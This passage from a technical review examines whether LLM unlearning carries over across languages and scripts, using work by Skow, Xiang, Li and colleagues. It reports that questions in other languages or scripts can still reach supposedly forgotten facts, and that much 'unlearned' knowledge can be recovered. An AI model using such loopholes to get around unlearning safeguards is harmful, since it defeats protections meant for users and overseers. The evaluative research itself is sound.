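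Forgetting spread somewhat more between languages with similar syntax. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, so syntax accounts for at most 16% of the variation. The significance tests treat the 90 language pairs as independent, although each language appears in 18 of them.

In a separate experiment, Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions it had answered with national stereotypes. Stereotyped answers became much rarer in all ten languages. The model had learned the stereotypes in pretraining, not from ten parallel translations, so it may represent them in a more shared form than the TOFU facts. Alternatively, the habit of answering "Unknown" may spread across languages more easily than the loss of a fact.

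### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

A low score after unlearning is hard to interpret without knowing how the model would score if it had never been trained on the facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) provide this comparison in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, with a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters separately in each of 27 languages. For each resulting model, they trained another on the same data without the facts to be forgotten.

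If $p_{\text{FT}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the correct answer, $p_{\text{U}}$ the probability after unlearning and $p_{\text{O}}$ the probability in the model that never saw the facts, the share of the knowledge still accessible is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}} - p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_{\text{O}}}$$

With values of 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2, $R$ is $0.15/0.6$, or 25%, so unlearning has removed 75%. Skow and colleagues stop unlearning once it has removed about 95% in the language of the unlearning data. Otherwise, a method could appear to spread well across languages just because it had damaged the model more.

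They compared three methods. GradDiff makes correct answers less likely for the facts to be forgotten and more likely for the rest. SimNPO also lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but its objective adjusts for their length. RMU pushes the internal representations of unwanted material towards a random vector. The table gives the percentage removed:

| Method | Question and answer in the learned language | Question in another language, answer in the learned one | Question and answer in another language |
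|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 |

With SimNPO and RMU, forgetting carries over better when the answer stays in the learned language. Blocking that language's words near the output would have this effect. But even RMU removed 63.5% of the access when both question and answer were in another language, so such a block cannot be the whole explanation. GradDiff's 110.5% means the model gave the correct answers an even lower probability than a model that had never seen them.

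The results behind these averages vary widely between languages. RMU removed at least 90% of the knowledge in only 18% of the other languages. The percentages in the last column are also shares of a small amount of knowledge, because learning the facts had raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the learned language.

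An example in Hindi suggests that unlearning can also depend on the script of the question. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, with answers in Devanagari, the usual script. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was in Devanagari, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

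Both versions had the same language, meaning and answer, so both should have failed if unlearning had removed the fact or blocked the answer near the output. The change must have depended on how the model processed the question's characters, which puts at least part of the change on the input side. This is the best evidence that forgetting limited to one form of a question does not have to come from the late layers.

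Other results from the benchmark link forgetting to the similarity of representations. Skow and colleagues taught models the facts in six languages, trained them to unlearn the facts in three, and tested the other three. Averaged over choices of the three unlearning languages, 25% to 54% of the knowledge remained accessible in the others, depending on the model and the set of languages. Their method, COVER, chooses the unlearning languages whose representations of unrelated questions best match those of the languages left out. On new sets of facts, it reduced the remaining access by 8% to 27% compared with the average choice.

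COVER helps because similarity between representations predicts where forgetting will spread. But it averages the representations over every layer, so its success does not show that the middle layers are responsible.

### Where unlearning changes the activations

Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's activations on the same questions before and after unlearning. At the last token, cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers for most languages, then fell sharply. They conclude that unlearning mainly alters the late layers and leaves the shared representations largely intact.

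The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Earlier changes can accumulate by the time they reach the output, and a difference can be meaningful even when cosine similarity is high. Xiang and colleagues also did not restore the original weights in any layer, so they could not tell which changes caused the forgetting.

Some of their own measurements point to an effect in earlier layers. They projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variation. For Chinese questions, the activations before and after unlearning formed clearly separate groups by layer 10 of 28, a relative depth of 0.36. For English questions, the activations before and after unlearning often remained in the same broad group, although those for individual questions had moved.

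They also separated the change for each question $i$ into two parts:

$$h_i^{\text{unlearned}} - h_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} = g + \varepsilon_i$$

$g$ is the average shift over all the questions, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains for a particular question. With every vector scaled to length 1, the size of $g$ was roughly constant from early to late layers in most languages, but in Chinese it rose sharply between about layers 8 and 18. The size of $\varepsilon_i$ grew towards the output.

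So only part of the change occurs in the late layers. A common shift that begins early could act as a general signal to refuse, which would explain how unlearning in English affects Turkish. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether the early shift has this effect, but because the shift exists, an explanation based only on the late layers is unlikely.

They also found that the unlearned model's activations did not return to those of the base model, and take this as a sign that the knowledge remained. But the base model is the wrong comparison, because the unlearned model was meant to retain what it had learned about 198 other authors. Its activations should therefore differ from the base model's even if it had completely forgotten the other two. A model trained only on the 198 authors, like the comparison models in the 174-language benchmark, would be a better reference.

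More direct evidence shows that unlearning hid much of the knowledge without deleting it. The researchers recovered about 50% of the knowledge that Qwen had lost and 90% of what Gemma had lost, without further training or access to the removed answers. Recovery worked to some degree in all five languages, and a random control recovered much less. The 50% and 90% figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tuned the test on the same questions they used to measure recovery. Even so, the recovered answers had to come from information still in the model.

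### Changing one layer at a time

Restricting unlearning to a single layer gives direct control over where the weights change. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) introduces a method for this called MUTE. It selects layers where CKA between languages is above average and sentences cluster only weakly by language, then changes the weights in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it selected layers 8 to 23.

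Li and colleagues first used LoRA to teach Llama the answers to exam questions on chemistry, history and law in seven languages. They then used RMU to remove the chemistry, training on English, Spanish and Portuguese. German, French, Hindi and Italian played no part in the unlearning. The scores below are average percentages of correct answers:

| Layer changed | Relative depth | Chemistry, all 7 languages | History and law, 3 training languages | History and law, 4 other languages |
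|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75 | 69 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1 | 62 | 32 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 1 | 65 | 47 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0 | 67 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 74 | 69 | 52 |

Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but ruined the model in languages outside the unlearning data. In German, for example, the history and law score fell from 58% to 1%. Changing layer 30 did almost nothing. Changing layer 9 or 16 cut the chemistry score to 0–2% in every language and left most other knowledge in place. Changing layer 9 worked about as well when the researchers trained on German, French and Italian instead.

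Gradient ascent on every layer, which trains the model to make the correct answers less likely, was worse at removing the chemistry answers while keeping other knowledge. Unlearning in Hindi alone lowered the Hindi chemistry score from 64% to 2% but left the scores in the other six languages unchanged. Unlearning in English, Spanish and Portuguese removed the answers in all seven languages, but only at a learning rate that also lowered the average history and law score from 59% to 20%.

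At first sight, Llama matches the prediction that changes in the shared middle layers affect every language, while changes near the output do not. The other models match it less well.

In Qwen2.5-7B, MUTE selected layer 19 of 28. Changing that layer lowered the average chemistry score over 12 languages from 43% to 16%, which left much of the knowledge accessible. Changing layer 12 lowered the score to 2%, even though layer 12 falls outside the region that MUTE identified as shared. History and law scores fell less than 2 percentage points further than they did with layer 19. Layer 23 falls inside the shared region, but changing it left the chemistry score at 34%. In this model, the similarity of languages at a layer poorly predicted whether changing that layer would work.

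BLOOM-7b1 had little knowledge to remove. Even after fine-tuning, it averaged 14% on chemistry and 8% on history and law. Changing layer 5 of 30 reduced chemistry to 0% and left the other subjects at 6%, but changing layer 2 gave almost the same result. Layer 5 is also an early layer rather than a middle one, at a relative depth of 0.17.

The unlearning method also matters. With SimNPO on Llama, changing layer 3 reduced chemistry to about 1% and left the history and law average at 60%, slightly above its original level. Changing layer 9 reduced chemistry to 0% and left the average at 59%. The damage to other languages from early changes may therefore be specific to methods such as RMU, which scramble representations directly. SLUG, which makes a single large update, did badly even in the layer chosen for it, leaving chemistry at 35% and cutting the other subjects to 31%.

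### Whether the facts were erased

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that changing the middle layers can block answers in languages absent from the unlearning data. They conclude that the change removes the knowledge itself, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

Llama scored 12% on the English chemistry questions before fine-tuning and 86% after fine-tuning on those same questions, so the test mostly measures whether the model can still give answers it had recently memorised. Knowledge from pretraining comes from many different contexts and may respond differently to unlearning, which limits the conclusion. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work with TOFU.

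The scores after unlearning, 0% to 2%, are also far below the 25% or so that guessing would score on these chemistry questions, which come from MMLU. This suggests that the model no longer answers them in a usable form. The base model's low scores, between 3% and 12%, probably have a similar cause. A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned only on history and law, which would have learned how to answer without learning the chemistry answers. If that model scored 25%, MUTE would have pushed Llama's score well below that of a model that never learned those answers.

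Skow and colleagues stopped RMU once it had removed 95% of the knowledge in one language, and the unlearning then spread unevenly to other languages. Li and colleagues ran RMU for 500 steps in three languages. Some of the difference in spread may come from this more extensive unlearning rather than from choosing the right layer.

The update at layer 30 may have failed, so the unchanged scores do not show that late changes leave knowledge intact. RMU is meant to make the representations of chemistry questions resemble a random vector. If it had done so at layer 30, the last two layers would have received scrambled input and the answers should have changed, but the English chemistry score stayed at exactly 86%.

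One possible reason is that the residual stream vector usually has a much larger norm near the output, so a single late layer has to add a larger vector to redirect it. Li and colleagues chose their settings for the middle layer and used the same ones at every depth. They report that changing the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and the number of steps did not help. But an update that has no effect cannot test the prediction about late blocking. Testing it would require making a late change that stops the English answers, then asking the same questions in German.

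The logit lens does not establish deletion either. Li and colleagues used it to measure how much probability the model's internal representations gave to the correct answers. For English chemistry, the figures were:

| Version of Llama | Probability of the correct answer under the lens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.0% | 12% |
| After learning the answers | 29.4% | 86% |
| After unlearning at layer 9 | 1.5% | 2% |
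| After unlearning at layer 16 | 2.4% | 0% |

The lens gives nearly the same reading for the model that could answer the questions as for the one that could not. If unlearning had only removed the facts, the reading should have returned to about 23%. Its fall to 1.5% shows that the representations no longer resemble any answer, which is the effect RMU trains for. Information can also remain in directions that the output step cannot decode.

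The weights give another reason to doubt that MUTE erased the knowledge. LoRA had spread the chemistry training over all 32 layers, and MUTE changed only one of them, so whatever the other 31 had learned is still there. Changing any one of layers 2, 4, 9 or 16 was enough to stop the answers, but each of those layers is unlikely to store all the same facts. More likely, each change keeps chemistry questions from reaching knowledge stored elsewhere, or keeps later layers from using it.

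Brief retraining could test this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their evaluation. The unlearned Llama and a model that had learned only history and law would both be retrained on half of the chemistry questions, then tested on the other half in English, German and Hindi. If the unlearned Llama gave the memorised answers in all three languages and the other model did not, the facts must have survived in Llama's weights. If the two models did equally well, the case for erasure would be much stronger.
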